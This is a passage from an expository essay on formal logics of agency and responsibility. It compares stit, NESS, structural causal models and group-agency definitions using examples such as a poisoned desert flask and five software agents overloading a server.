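The first car is more responsible because its brakes would have been more effective. The two figures add up to 88 points, the difference between the certain crash and the 12% chance that would have remained if both cars had braked.

This measure also gives sensible results for the vase. When both robots carry it, each could have reduced the chance of ruin by 0 points with the other's action fixed, and by 30 points if the other had left the vase alone, so each gets 15. When only A carries it, A gets 30 and B gets 0. The measure assumes that everyone else would have done their best, which is unrealistic, and Mu and Najib do not present it as a prediction. The assumption makes an agent's share depend on what cooperative partners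 could have achieved, even if the actual partners were careless.

### Hail outside, a leak inside

The choice between fixed and free also matters for events that no agent controls. This is easy to miss in the vase story, because the vase was safe indoors in any weather. Suppose instead that a lone robot must leave the vase either outside, where there is a 10% chance that hail will break it, or inside, where there is a 20% chance that a leak will ruin it. The robot puts it outside, it hails, and there is no leak.

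Suppose first that the hail and the leak are left to chance. The robot is then the only agent, so there are no others to hold fixed, and the two passive definitions become the same. The robot is not responsible, because a leak was possible inside and so it could not have excluded the ruin.

If we instead treat nature as an agent that chooses whether it hails and whether the pipe leaks, we hold its actual choice of "hail, no leak" fixed along with the other agents' choices. Given that choice, the vase would have been intact inside, so the robot is responsible. The robot's action and circumstances are the same as before, and only the way we model nature has changed.

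The model with nature as an agent compares the two positions in the weather that actually came, which the robot could not have known when it chose. This hindsight helps an engineer find what made the difference on this occasion, which was that the vase was outside. But it is an unfair basis for blame, because the robot picked the safer place.

Adding probabilities does not solve the problem. Modelling the weather as chance gives probabilities of 10% outside and 20% inside, so the robot is not responsible. Modelling it as nature's choice and holding that choice fixed gives 100% and 0%, so the robot is responsible again. Leaving nature's choice free gives 10% and 20%, the same as modelling the weather as chance. A modeller who wants to hold other robots' choices fixed, but not to judge with hindsight about the weather, therefore has to leave nature's choice free.

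Even the non-probabilistic verdict in the robot's favour is right partly by accident. If the chance of hail were 90% and the chance of a leak 1%, putting the vase outside would be reckless. But keeping it inside still would not have ruled out its ruin, so the robot would still not be responsible under the passive definitions, though it would be under Streit's probabilistic ones if the hail and the leak are left to chance.

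### Is the safest option always required?

Holding an agent responsible whenever another option would have made the harm less likely is a strict standard, because the agent is then responsible for any harm that occurs unless it chose the safest option. Gladyshev and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a 0.001% risk of an accident at its current speed. Speeding up would raise the risk to 0.005%, and stopping in a car park would reduce it to zero. If the car keeps its speed and has an accident, it is responsible under Streit's principle, because it could have stopped, and also under both passive definitions. Naumov and Tao prove that if a group is blamable for an outcome in one possible course of events, it is blamable in every course of events where that outcome occurs. So under the others-free definition, a car that crashes at a steady speed is just as blamable as one that crashes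 after speeding up.

Gladyshev and colleagues suggest comparing the risk after the agent's choice with the risk before it. Under this rule, only speeding up counts against the car. But the rule is too lenient with the health-care program. It would not count a treatment with a 55% risk of death against the program, even though one with a 10% risk was available, because the patient had a 60% chance of dying without treatment. Gladyshev and colleagues accept that different settings call for different definitions. Their definitions also cover risks that did no harm. The researchers do not settle whether to hold other agents' actions fixed. They leave them free, but note that another recent probabilistic framework fixes them.

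Much of the difference between these two cases probably comes from what each agent would have had to give up by choosing the safer option. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) starts from a definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, in which blame depends on both how much likelier the agent's action made the outcome and what the agent would have had to give up to affect it. People generally don't blame someone who could have prevented a harm only by giving up their own life. Stopping the car would have removed a tiny risk but prevented the journey altogether. The health-care program, at least as described, would have lost nothing comparable by choosing the safest treatment. Stit models don't represent what an agent gives up by acting, so a modeller has to add it.

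Defining responsibility by chances faces a deeper objection. Fenton-Glynn points out in *Probabilistic Actual Causation* that causes do not always raise the probability of their effects, and that an event can raise the probability of something it does not cause. In the hail case, for example, putting the vase outside cut the chance of ruin from 20% to 10%, yet it is part of why the hail broke the vase.

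In the opposite case, robot A moves the vase to the edge of a shelf, where it is more likely to fall, but a burglar smashes it with a hammer before it can. A had an option that made the vase less likely to break, so A is responsible under Streit's definition with the others free, provided that the burglar was no less likely to come when the vase was at the edge. Hiller and Heitzig would accept some responsibility here, which they call "counterfactual", because they argue that an agent who raises the chance of a harm should not escape responsibility just because the harm did not come about as a result. That may be a good reason to criticise A for taking the risk, but it does not make A responsible for what the burglar did. We also cannot tell from the chances alone whether the vase fell or the hammer hit it.

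## How do these logics find the actual cause when several causes compete?

Robot A pushed the vase to the edge of the shelf, but the burglar's hammer broke it. "The hammer broke the vase" is a claim about *actual causation*, meaning what produced an outcome on a particular occasion. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) gives a similar example, "Suzy's throw caused the window to break".

Passive responsibility instead depends on whether an agent could have prevented the outcome. A person can cause a harm without having been able to prevent it, because something else would have done the same damage. A bystander can also fail to prevent a harm that somebody else caused.

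### The desert traveller

The legal scholar J. A. McLaughlin described a puzzle of this kind in the 1920s. As Crocker (2016) retells it, one person puts salt in a hiker's water keg, another steals the keg, and the hiker dies of dehydration. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré later replaced the salt with poison. In Sergot's version, *a* poisons a traveller's flask, *b* pricks a hole in it, and the traveller sets off into the desert. The poison leaks away, and the traveller dies of thirst. Crocker thinks we cannot hold the poisoner liable for more than an attempt.

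Stit gives nearly the opposite answer. Suppose that the traveller is certain to go, and that he survives only if nobody tampers with the flask. Neither *a* nor *b* alone could have saved him, because the other's action would still have killed him. So neither is passively responsible, whether we leave the other's action free or hold it fixed. Once *a* has poisoned the flask, the traveller will die whatever *b* does, so *a* is actively responsible for the death and *b*, who acts later, is not. *a* is therefore the only one responsible under any of the three definitions, even though nobody drank the poison.

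We could instead describe the outcome as "the traveller dies of thirst". Only *b* guaranteed that, and *b* could have avoided it. But to describe the outcome this way, we must already know which action killed him.

### But-for and NESS

Lawyers often use the *but-for test*, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Canavotto (2020) expresses this test in a stit logic in *Where Responsibility Takes You*. The test is met if the outcome occurred and, given what the other agents did, every alternative open to the agent would have prevented it. Passive responsibility with the others' actions held fixed requires only one alternative that would have prevented the outcome. The two conditions therefore agree when the agent has just two options, as robot A does when it carries the vase outside.

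The test fails when a second cause would have done the same damage if the first had not, which philosophers call *preemption*. The traveller, for example, would have died of poison if *b* had left the flask alone. The test also fails under *overdetermination*, when two causes operate and each is enough. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives the example of two arsonists who each drop a match when one match would have started the fire. Neither is a but-for cause, even though the fire was set deliberately.

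The *NESS test* (necessary element of a sufficient set) handles the arsonists better. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) quotes Richard Wright's wording, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of actual earlier conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each match forms a sufficient set by itself, and that set no longer suffices without the match, so each arsonist is a cause.

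In Canavotto's version, the sets consist of actions that agents actually performed. An action is a NESS cause if it belongs to a joint action that guarantees the outcome and no smaller part of that joint action would guarantee it. If we treat the poisoning and the pricking as simultaneous, each guarantees the traveller's death, so both are NESS causes. The test now counts *b* as a cause but still does not exclude *a*, because it treats preemption as overdetermination.

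### Actions that oppose one another

Canavotto, Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets refined stit by adding labels for *action types*, such as "Alice shoots Dan", and a list of which actions *oppose* which others. One action opposes another if it generally interferes with the other, even if it does not always stop it. An outcome is an *expected result* of an action if it follows in every possible case where the agent performs the action and no one's action opposes it.

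Canavotto uses these ideas to define three kinds of responsibility:

- **Potential responsibility:** the outcome occurred, it was not settled, and it was an expected result of what the agent did.
- **Strong responsibility:** the agent is potentially responsible, had another option, and performed an action that was a but-for cause.
- **Plain responsibility:** the agent is potentially responsible, had another option, and performed an action that was a NESS cause.

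In one of Canavotto's cases, Alice shoots and kills Dan while Beth, a bystander, stands petrified. Beth could have hit Alice's arm and made her miss.

| Alice | Beth | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| **shoots** | **stands still** | **dies** |
| shoots | hits Alice's arm | survives |
| stands still | stands still | survives |
| stands still | hits Alice's arm | survives |

Alice's choice did not guarantee Dan's death, since Beth might have hit Alice's arm, so Alice is not actively responsible. But hitting her arm would oppose the shooting, and Dan dies whenever Alice shoots unopposed, so his death is an expected result. The shot is also a but-for cause, because Dan would have lived if Alice had not fired. It is a NESS cause too, because the shot and Beth's standing still guarantee the death together but not separately. Alice is therefore responsible in these three senses.

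Beth's action, standing still, also passes the but-for and NESS tests. But Dan's death is not an expected result of that action, because he survives if Alice does not shoot. Beth is therefore not responsible in any of the three senses.

Canavotto then adds Carl, who also fires at Dan, and Diana, who runs in front of Carl's bullet. Carl is potentially responsible, because his shot would have killed Dan if nobody had opposed it, but he is not strongly or plainly responsible. This matches the legal difference between murder and attempted murder.

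The traveller's poisoner should not get the same verdict as Carl. Pricking the flask opposes the poisoning just as Diana's action opposes Carl's shot, but pricking the flask is itself fatal, whereas Diana's action did not kill Dan. The poisoning therefore still guarantees the traveller's death, and *a* is plainly responsible along with *b*. In Canavotto's logic, opposition determines what an action was expected to do, regardless of whether an opposed action had its effect.

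The refinement also handles chance badly. If robot A carries the vase outside, the vase is not expected to be ruined, because it stays intact in dry weather even if nobody opposes A. So A is not responsible in any of the three senses. A modeller could treat nature as an agent that "opposes" A by staying dry, but this is hardly what "oppose" means.

Another problem arises when an agent's action is already settled. If Alice were certain to shoot, Beth would be responsible for the death and Alice would not. Canavotto accepts this result but argues that we would need to know how Alice came to have no other option.

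### Tracing an effect back to particular moves

In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (AAAI 2026), Karimian, Khan and Lespérance look for causes in a sequence of rounds. All agents move simultaneously in each round, and each combination of moves has exactly one result, so the outcome doesn't depend on chance.

The method starts with the round in which the effect became true and stayed true. It replaces moves in that round with "wait", a move with no effects, until the remaining moves are a minimal set that still produces the effect. It then finds the earlier moves that made this set possible and ensured it would work. Repeating this step gives a causal chain.

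In the main example, Suzy and Billy throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stones are small, so she needs two throws to break the bottle, while Billy needs only one.

| Round | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | picks up two stones | does something irrelevant |
| 2 | throws | picks up a stone |
| 3 | does something irrelevant | does something irrelevant |
| 4 | throws | throws |

The bottle breaks in round 4. There are two complete minimal chains. In one, Suzy picks up the stones and makes both of her throws, and in the other, Billy picks up a stone and throws it. No chain contains both final throws, because either would have been enough to break the bottle.

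In a second scenario, Suzy's second throw breaks the bottle in round 3 and Billy throws in round 4. Billy's throw is not in any chain because the bottle is already broken. Definitions based on prevention can miss this difference. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) discusses the usual version of the story, in which both throw and Suzy's stone hits first. A measure based on who could have avoided the outcome gives each a responsibility of one half, while a measure based on actual causes gives Billy zero.

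The desert traveller is harder, because the pricking took effect before the poison could. If the effect is "the traveller is dead", it becomes true when he sets off. We then find when it became true that setting off would kill him. That happened when *a* poisoned the flask, and *b*'s pricking did not change it. The chain therefore contains the poisoning and the journey but not the pricking, which is wrong. As with plain stit, we get the right answer if we specify the effect as death by thirst.

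### Causing, being able to prevent, and doing nothing

Karimian and colleagues also compare causation with what agents could have prevented. In their attempted-murder example, two killers each add half a lethal dose to a drink. A waiter serves it in the next round, and a guard who could have intervened does not intervene. If the waiter had not served the drink, one of the killers would have served it a round later.

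Karimian and colleagues call an agent or group *causally* responsible if every member contributed a move to the same complete minimal chain. They define *strategic* responsibility as a version of passive responsibility in which the other agents keep to their strategies. *Combined* responsibility requires both causal and strategic responsibility.

| | Causal | Strategic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
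| The two killers together | yes | yes | yes |
| The waiter | yes | no | no |
| The guard | no | yes | no |

So an agent can cause an outcome it could not have prevented, or not cause one it could have prevented. The waiter is not strategically responsible because we hold the others' *strategies* fixed, including the killer's plan to serve the drink if nobody else did. If we held only their actual *moves* fixed, nobody would have served the drink without the waiter, so the waiter would be strategically responsible. When agents have backup plans, we therefore have to decide whether to hold fixed what they did or what they would have done.

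Karimian and colleagues state the premise behind the guard's result: "Doing nothing is not an actual cause." An agent that only waits can therefore never be causally responsible, so it can never have combined responsibility either. Suppose a monitoring program whose only job is to block fraudulent payments lets one through. It may be strategically responsible for the loss, but anyone who required combined responsibility would have to excuse it.

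Berreby and colleagues, by contrast, count some omissions as causes, and Beth's standing still is a cause under both of Canavotto's tests. But if everyone who could have prevented a harm were responsible for it, too many bystanders would be responsible. Canavotto notes that Anglo-American criminal law generally punishes a failure to act only if the person had a duty of care or had created the danger. The monitoring program differs from a bystander because it has a job to do, which a logic of causes and choices does not represent. Karimian and colleagues suggest adding obligations.

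### What structural causal models add

Researchers who study actual causation more often use *structural causal models*, which describe a situation with variables and equations for how each variable depends on others. One can *intervene* by setting a variable to a new value, then use the remaining equations to work out what follows.

Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, use a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl in its modified form. Some facts X caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

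1. X and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. Changing X would have removed the outcome, if we hold some set of other variables at their actual values. This set may be empty, which gives the but-for test.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

This definition can identify the cause of the desert traveller's death. We include a variable for whether he drinks poison, which he does if *a* poisons the flask and *b* does not prick it. He dies if he drinks poison or has nothing to drink. He actually drank no poison. If we hold that fixed and suppose that *b* did not prick the flask, he survives, so the pricking caused his death. If we suppose instead that *a* did not poison the flask, he still dies of thirst whichever actual facts we hold fixed, so the poisoning did not cause his death.

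Plain stit cannot make this comparison because it covers only possible worlds, and in every possible world a traveller who drinks from an intact, poisoned flask drinks poison. An intervention can break that connection, but the result depends on whether the model includes the right variable. If the model specifies only that either action leads to death, then the two actions together are a cause, but neither is a cause by itself.

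Structural models can also show the direction of an influence. In Sergot's example, a person on a high building may jump, and an observer may scream, but only if the person jumps. There are three possible worlds: a jump with a scream, a jump without one, and neither. If the fall is always fatal, the person dies in every world where the observer screams, so according to stit, the observer sees to it that the person dies. Now suppose that the scream always startles the person into jumping, though the person may also jump unprompted. The same three worlds are possible, so stit gives the same result, which now seems reasonable. The structural equations would differ, because the scream depends on the jump in the first case and the jump depends on the scream in the second. Sergot shows that a stit model can also distinguish the cases by splitting each into steps.

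Standard structural models are deterministic once we fix the background conditions. If rain is one of these conditions, A's carrying the vase outside caused its ruin. As in a stit model that holds nature's choice fixed, we judge the action given the actual weather. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) drops the requirement that the equations have a unique result, and *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) defines actual causation for these models.

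*AUDITA* (2026) uses structural models to audit autonomous multi-agent AI systems. Its method first discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, then applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the rest. Deciding what caused what is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method is fast for every large case, so the method searches only limited parts of an incident.

Stit has the advantage of representing what agents were able to do. Kerkhove and colleagues consider structural models less suitable for reasoning about abilities and strategies. In their example, a car's obstacle detector signals to a driving assistant, which brakes while the human driver is distracted. The signal is a but-for cause of avoiding a collision. But the equations make the detector signal whenever there is an obstacle, so turning it off by intervention does not show that it had a choice. In a stit model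 with the obstacle already present, the detector would see to nothing, like any deterministic program with a fixed input.

Kerkhove and colleagues connect the two approaches by translating a structural model into a game, in which the values of an agent's variable become that agent's possible actions. They then relate actual causes to a group's ability to prevent the outcome while the other agents follow the original equations. The translation gives the detector an alternative action, but the modeller still has to decide whether the detector could really have taken it.

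## What does it mean for a group of agents to bring something about?

Some outcomes take several agents to bring about. Suppose five software agents share a server, and at noon each either sends it a large request or does not. The server fails if it gets three or more of these requests. The agents' choices combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and the server fails in 16 of them. No single agent can make the server fail or guarantee that it stays up.

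As with the two robots, a group's choice is the overlap of its members' choices. Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, explain this with a grid that they credit to John von Neumann. One agent picks a row, another picks a column, and their joint choice is the cell where the two meet. If one has three options and the other has four, the pair has twelve joint choices.

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 all send requests. Their combined choices leave four possible worlds, which differ only in what agents 4 and 5 do. The server fails in all four, so the three agents together guarantee the failure. The choices of agents 1 and 2 alone leave eight possible worlds. In one of these, no other agent sends a request and the server keeps running, so the pair does not guarantee the failure.

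### Idle members

Adding a member to a group cannot enlarge the overlap, so a larger group guarantees everything that a smaller group inside it guarantees. If agents 1, 2 and 3 send requests while 4 and 5 do nothing, all five together also "see to it" that the server fails. Khaitovich jokes in *Fixing group STIT* (2023) that by this reasoning he belongs to one group that took part in war crimes and another that made an outstanding contribution to mathematics.

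Active responsibility and both kinds of passive responsibility have this feature, because a group can prevent whatever any smaller group inside it can prevent. To keep the lists short, the table gives only the smallest groups that meet each definition.

| Who sends | Active | Passive, others free | Passive, others fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1, 2 and 3 | the three senders together | any three agents (10 groups) | each sender alone |
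| Agents 1 to 4 | any three senders (4 groups) | any three agents (10 groups) | any two senders (6 groups) |
| All five | any three agents (10 groups) | any three agents (10 groups) | any three agents (10 groups) |

When all five agents send, no individual is responsible under any of the definitions. If one agent had held back, the server would still have received four requests. Three agents would have had to hold back to save it, so each of the ten possible groups of three is responsible under both passive definitions.

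When exactly three agents send requests, each could have saved the server by holding back, if we hold the others' actions fixed. Each is therefore passively responsible on its own in this sense. If two more requests were sent, none of the three would be individually responsible in this way, although they would be doing the same thing.

When the other agents are free, the answer is the same in every row, because this definition depends on what a group could have prevented, not on what its members did. That makes it a poor way to find out who took part. For example, when only agents 1, 2 and 3 send, it still counts the group of 3, 4 and 5, even though 4 and 5 sent nothing.

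### Groups with no member to spare

Belnap and Perloff take their examples from *The Three Musketeers*. In one, four friends scrape together nine or ten pistoles. Even if the three musketeers raised the money and d'Artagnan's choice made no difference, the four friends would still have seen to it that they had the money. Belnap and Perloff call a member *essential* if the group would not have guaranteed the outcome without that member. A group *strictly* sees to an outcome when all its members are essential or, equivalently, when the group guarantees the outcome and no smaller group within it does.

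Sergot uses an equivalent condition, written Δ, and shows that one can check it by leaving out each member in turn. If any smaller group guarantees the outcome, so does at least one of the groups with a single member missing. For a group of ten, one therefore checks ten smaller groups instead of 1,023.

Belnap and Perloff prove that when a group strictly sees to an outcome, it also sees to it that no smaller group within it guarantees that outcome. Without this result, strict agency could have been useless for writing rules, because half of its definition says what smaller groups do *not* do, and a group does not always see to what others fail to do. The result holds because whether a smaller group guarantees an outcome depends only on its members' choices, which the larger group's choice already fixes. For example, when agents 1, 2 and 3 strictly bring down the server, they also see to it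 that no two of them would have been enough.

An order or a ban can therefore refer to strict agency, but Belnap and Perloff think it usually should not. When the Queen sends her ladies-in-waiting to fetch her diamond tags, she presumably doesn't mind if one of them turns out to be unnecessary. With bans, the strict reading gives absurd results. The four friends are advised not to spend more than 6,000 livres in total. If Porthos alone spends more than that, the other three are inessential, so the four have not *strictly* overspent and, on this reading, have followed the advice.

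The server example has the same problem. A rule that forbids the five agents from strictly bringing the server down is impossible to break, because three of them are enough to do it. A ban on what a group does should use the plain operator, even though the strict one is better for finding out afterwards who did it.

### Spare members and indispensable ones

An agent can contribute to an outcome without being essential to the group that brings it about. In another of Belnap and Perloff's examples, two men independently make sure that Cardinal Richelieu learns of a secret meeting. Either man would have been enough, so neither is essential to the pair. But neither is a *mere bystander*, meaning an agent who is not essential to any group that guaranteed the outcome. Belnap and Perloff would reserve the term "free rider" for mere bystanders.

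When all five agents send requests to the server, none is a mere bystander, because each belongs to six of the ten strict groups. When only agents 1, 2 and 3 send requests, agents 4 and 5 are mere bystanders.

Sergot looks for a form of collective agency that at most one group can have. The one he settles on, written Γ, requires that the group guarantees the outcome and that every member is indispensable, given what everyone else did:

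[G]φ, and ¬[Ag∖{x}]φ for every member x of G

Two different groups cannot both meet this condition. If they did, one of them would have a member, x, who is not in the other. The other group would guarantee the outcome without x, so x would not be indispensable. To find the group quickly, we can list every agent without whom the rest would not have guaranteed the outcome. If the listed agents guaranteed it together, they are the group. Otherwise, no group meets the condition.

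Sergot also tries a form between these two, Δ⁺, which adds to Δ the requirement that the agents outside the group did not guarantee the outcome themselves. He rejects it because of an example in which any two people can hold a spring-loaded door shut. If three people push, each pair satisfies Δ⁺. If four push, no pair does, because the other two would have held the door shut anyway. The same happens if we add a sixth agent to the server example. The table gives the number of groups that meet each condition.

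| Form | What it requires | 3 of 5 send | 5 of 5 send | 6 of 6 send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | G guaranteed the failure, which was not settled | 4 | 16 | 42 |
| Δ (strict) | also, no smaller group inside G guaranteed it | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Δ⁺ | also, the agents outside G did not guarantee it | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Γ | G guaranteed it, and every member was indispensable | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All the forms except the first agree when exactly enough agents take part. Γ then picks out the three senders, and each is also passively responsible with the others fixed. When more agents take part than necessary, nobody is indispensable, so no group meets Γ. Sergot finds this natural in the door example. For an investigator it is a serious gap, since a server that fails after receiving five requests has not failed by itself. Δ still picks out several overlapping groups in these cases, but gives no reason to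 prefer one.

### Adding a power dip

Now suppose that three requests bring the server down only if the power also dips, which no agent controls. All five agents send requests, the power dips, and the server fails. The agents' joint choice leaves open a world without a dip, in which the server survives, so not even all five together are actively responsible. Every form in the last table requires a guarantee, so no group meets any of them.

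The passive results do not change. With two requests or fewer, the server stays up whether or not the power dips, so the same groups as before could have prevented the failure.

Belnap and Perloff suggest a way to keep the stronger forms. They accept that people seldom guarantee the outcomes we ordinarily say they bring about, but argue that people can guarantee that an outcome is *probable*. Aramis, for example, can guarantee only that Lord de Winter is highly likely to learn of Milady's crimes. They would keep the stit operator unchanged and make the probability part of the outcome.

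If the chance of a dip is 10%, for example, any three senders guarantee that the chance of failure is 10% instead of zero. We can then apply Δ and Γ to "the server is at risk", and they give the same groups as they did for "the server fails" without the dip. Sergot's formula for the firing squad is similar, since it identifies who guaranteed that the death was possible. In both cases, though, the group has guaranteed only the risk. We have to add separately that the server failed.

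### Agents that never agreed to act together

The five agents may have sent their requests for unrelated reasons, without knowing about one another, so it may seem odd to say that they did anything *together*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* mentions that people, too, might jointly cause severe environmental damage without any of them intending to.

Sergot's forms cover such cases. He calls the agency "unwitting" because it requires no plan or intention, and an agent need not know that the others exist. He adds a third agent, *c*, to his example of the tilting table. When *a* lifts its end, *b* does not, and the vase falls, both Δ and Γ pick out the pair *a* and *b* and leave out *c*, who could not affect the table. The forms therefore distinguish contributors from bystanders using only what each agent did and could have done, but they do not show whether the contributors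 planned the outcome together or their actions combined by chance.

Khaitovich objects that not every set of agents is a group. Dozens of people may be going to the same museum, and even know this about one another, without going together. His restricted version of group stit therefore specifies, for each set of agents, the worlds in which they act as a group. It can also express whether membership was voluntary, meaning that every member could have avoided it.

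To explain what makes a set of agents a group, Khaitovich imagines two captives who must play rock-paper-scissors every morning. The loser dies, but if they draw, both live until the next day. If the captives can talk to each other, they will agree to always show the same sign. Khaitovich infers the agreement from how they act, because members of a group should at least not act against its shared aim. He admits that the logic cannot distinguish a group that one member betrayed from agents who never had a shared aim. On this account, the five agents at the server are not a group, and nothing they cause is something they do together.

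Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, criticises most earlier logics for going to one of two extremes. When a group brings something about, either every larger group containing it does so too, or none does. Troquard's alternative depends on who helps whom. Agent *i* successfully assists agent *j* to achieve φ when *j* tries to achieve φ and *i* brings it about that φ holds if *j* tries:

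E*ᵢ*(A*ⱼ*φ → φ) ∧ A*ⱼ*φ

Here E*ᵢ* means "*i* brings it about that" and A*ⱼ* means "*j* tries to bring it about that". A *cohesion network* for a group specifies which of its subgroups must help which others, and every member must appear in it. The group *cohesively* brings about φ if all the help specified by at least one permitted network takes place. For instance, when three people lift a piano, each helps the other two.

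To apply this to the server, suppose the agents are attackers who want it to fail, and that sending a request counts as trying. We can also read "brings about" as the deliberative stit operator, although Troquard's logic is more general. If all five send, agent 1 helps 2 and 3, and agent 4 helps 2 and 5. This network includes everyone, so the five attackers cohesively brought down the server. Under the strict definition, the five did not bring it down, because three would have been enough. If only agents 1, 2 and 3 send, no larger group counts, because 4 and 5 neither try nor help. These results seem closer than those of Δ or Γ to how people would describe an attack.

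But if each agent sends its request for its own purposes, none of them is trying to make the server fail, so no group cohesively brings the failure about under any network. Troquard's definition requires the members of a group to have the same goal, but they don't need to have an agreement or even know that they belong to a group. Troquard's earlier paper, *Reasoning about coalitional agency and ability in the logics of "bringing-it-about"*, gives the example of two scholars who start chatting at a conference and end up taking a walk in the park without having planned one. Troquard treats trying as something an outside observer attributes to an agent, so software can count as trying, but someone has to decide what it was trying to do.

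When agents never agreed on anything, which definitions apply depends on whether they had a common aim. If they had one, Troquard's definition can include everyone who helped and leave out those who were idle. Otherwise, only the unwitting forms apply. These can show that the agents' choices were jointly sufficient for the harm, which is a weaker claim than saying they acted together.

### The price of talking about groups

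A logic is *decidable* if an algorithm can determine, for any formula, whether some model makes it true. Stit is decidable when its formulas mention only individual agents. Balbiani and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-complete for one agent and NEXPTIME-complete for two or more, so solving it can take a very long time.

Formulas about groups change this. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, proved two results for group stit with three or more agents:

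- No algorithm can determine, for every formula, whether some model makes it true.
- No finite set of axiom schemas, with the usual rules of inference, is enough to prove all the formulas that are true in every model.

Both results depend on independence, the assumption that every combination of the agents' choices is possible. Independence makes the following equivalence true for any two groups, where G∩H contains the agents who belong to both:

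[G∩H]φ ↔ [G][H]φ

Suppose there are three agents, and take any two worlds in which agent 1 makes the same choice. We can get from the first world to the second by changing agent 3's choice while keeping those of 1 and 2 fixed, and then changing agent 2's choice while keeping those of 1 and 3 fixed. Independence ensures that the intermediate world exists. So "agent 1 guarantees φ" is equivalent to "agents 1 and 2 guarantee that agents 1 and 3 guarantee φ".

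By repeating this, we can rewrite every formula using only the group of all agents and the groups that leave out exactly one agent. If we picture the worlds as points in a grid with one dimension for each agent, holding everyone but agent 3 fixed means moving along the third dimension. Logicians already knew that the logic of such grids is undecidable in three or more dimensions, and Herzig and Schwarzentruber translated that logic into group stit. Khaitovich points out that these grids can encode the tiling problem, which is the problem of deciding whether copies of some given tiles can cover an infinite floor so that neighbouring edges match. No algorithm can solve it for every set of tiles.

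Without independence, the world in the middle may not exist, and the equivalence fails. The remaining logic is much simpler. Each group's operator obeys the axioms of the modal logic S5, and a group guarantees whatever any of its subgroups guarantees. Sergot's logic has no independence axiom, and he describes it as a trivial modification of the logic of *distributed knowledge*, which is what the members of a group would know if they pooled their information. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every world it cannot rule out, and pooling information means taking the overlap of the members' sets of such worlds. *Ability and knowledge* defines both group action and distributed knowledge as overlaps of this kind. The logic of distributed knowledge is decidable and has a finite set of axioms.

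There are also ways to keep independence. Herzig and Schwarzentruber show that the problem drops to NP-complete when the groups in the formulas are nested, so that of any two groups one contains the other. This would suit reasoning about an agent, its team and the whole system in a hierarchy, but not about two rival teams. Grossi and colleagues translate group stit into a decidable logic, assuming a limit on the number of choices each agent has. Khaitovich keeps independence for individual agents, but his logic is also decidable because it lets a set of agents act as a group in only some worlds. Troquard's logic is decidable for every class of cohesion networks.

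### Which version suits software agents?

Undecidability concerns questions about *every* possible model, such as whether two rules about groups could ever conflict in a system of three or more agents. It doesn't prevent us from finding out who brought down a particular server, because for that we need only evaluate formulas in one finite model. With 32 worlds we can do this by hand, and Sergot has implemented a program that does it for larger systems.

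The size of the model is a more practical problem. Twenty agents with two choices each produce over a million worlds. If ten requests are enough to bring down the server and all twenty agents send one, there are 184,756 strict groups. Γ takes at most 21 checks, one for each agent and one for the resulting group, but here it would give no group.

For general rules, Grossi and colleagues assume a limit on the number of choices. This is reasonable if the choices are commands from a fixed list, but a language model can write so many different commands that the limit would be useless in practice. A modeller would have to sort the commands into a few types, such as "sends a request" and "does not send a request".

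Independence is more plausible for commands than for their effects, as with the two people at the narrow door. Belnap and Perloff consider a case in which Porthos can use the friends' few pistoles to repay a debt and Athos can use the same pistoles to buy meals, so the two choices seem incompatible. They reply that if Porthos can guarantee that he repays the debt, then Athos cannot guarantee the meals, because he depends on Porthos leaving him the money. Similarly, two programs can both *request* the last free block of memory, but at most one can have the power to guarantee getting it.

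Sometimes even the commands are not independent. One program may lock another out before it can issue a command, or several agents may be copies of one model that respond identically to the same input. Sergot's version is then the better choice. It is also safer for reconstructing an incident, since it does not assume that combinations the system rules out are possible.

Leaving out a combination of choices is risky, because it can change who counts as having brought about the outcome. Suppose that in every log an investigator has seen, agents 2 and 3 send a request whenever agent 1 does. If the model includes only worlds that fit this pattern, agent 1 alone guarantees the server's failure and is the only member of a strict group. That would be right if agent 1's request triggered the other two within the same step. It would be wrong if all three were merely running on the same schedule,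 because agent 1 would then have no control over the other two. The investigator therefore needs a reason to think that each missing combination was impossible, not just that it never happened.

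## Can a group be responsible when none of its members is?

When all five agents sent large requests to the server, groups of three were responsible for its failure, but no single agent was responsible under any of the three stit definitions. This is a *responsibility gap*: a bad outcome occurs and a given definition finds no individual responsible. The opposite is *diffusion*, where a definition finds several individuals responsible for the same outcome. (People also speak of a responsibility gap when a machine does harm and there is no human to blame, which is a different problem.)

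In a responsibility gap, nobody is answerable for the harm. When responsibility is diffused, each agent can leave it to the others to prevent the harm, or blame them afterwards. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, illustrate the gap with a clemency case that Shi also discusses, in which a board and a governor must both agree to spare a prisoner on death row.

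| | Governor refuses | Governor grants |
|---|---|---|
| **Board does not support** | executed | executed |
| **Board supports** | executed | spared |

Suppose they decide at the same moment, both refuse, and a DNA test later shows the prisoner was innocent. Neither could have saved the prisoner, whether we leave the other's decision free or hold it fixed, so there is a gap under both passive definitions. But each refusal guaranteed the execution, so both are actively responsible.

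The results are reversed for two factories whose waste kills the fish in a river only if both pollute. If both do, neither factory guaranteed the deaths, so neither is actively responsible. But each could have prevented them, so both are passively responsible.

We could therefore call an agent responsible if it meets any of the definitions. This would close the gap in both examples, but not in the cases of the five senders and the two shooters whose bullets together made a death certain.

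### Blaming the group

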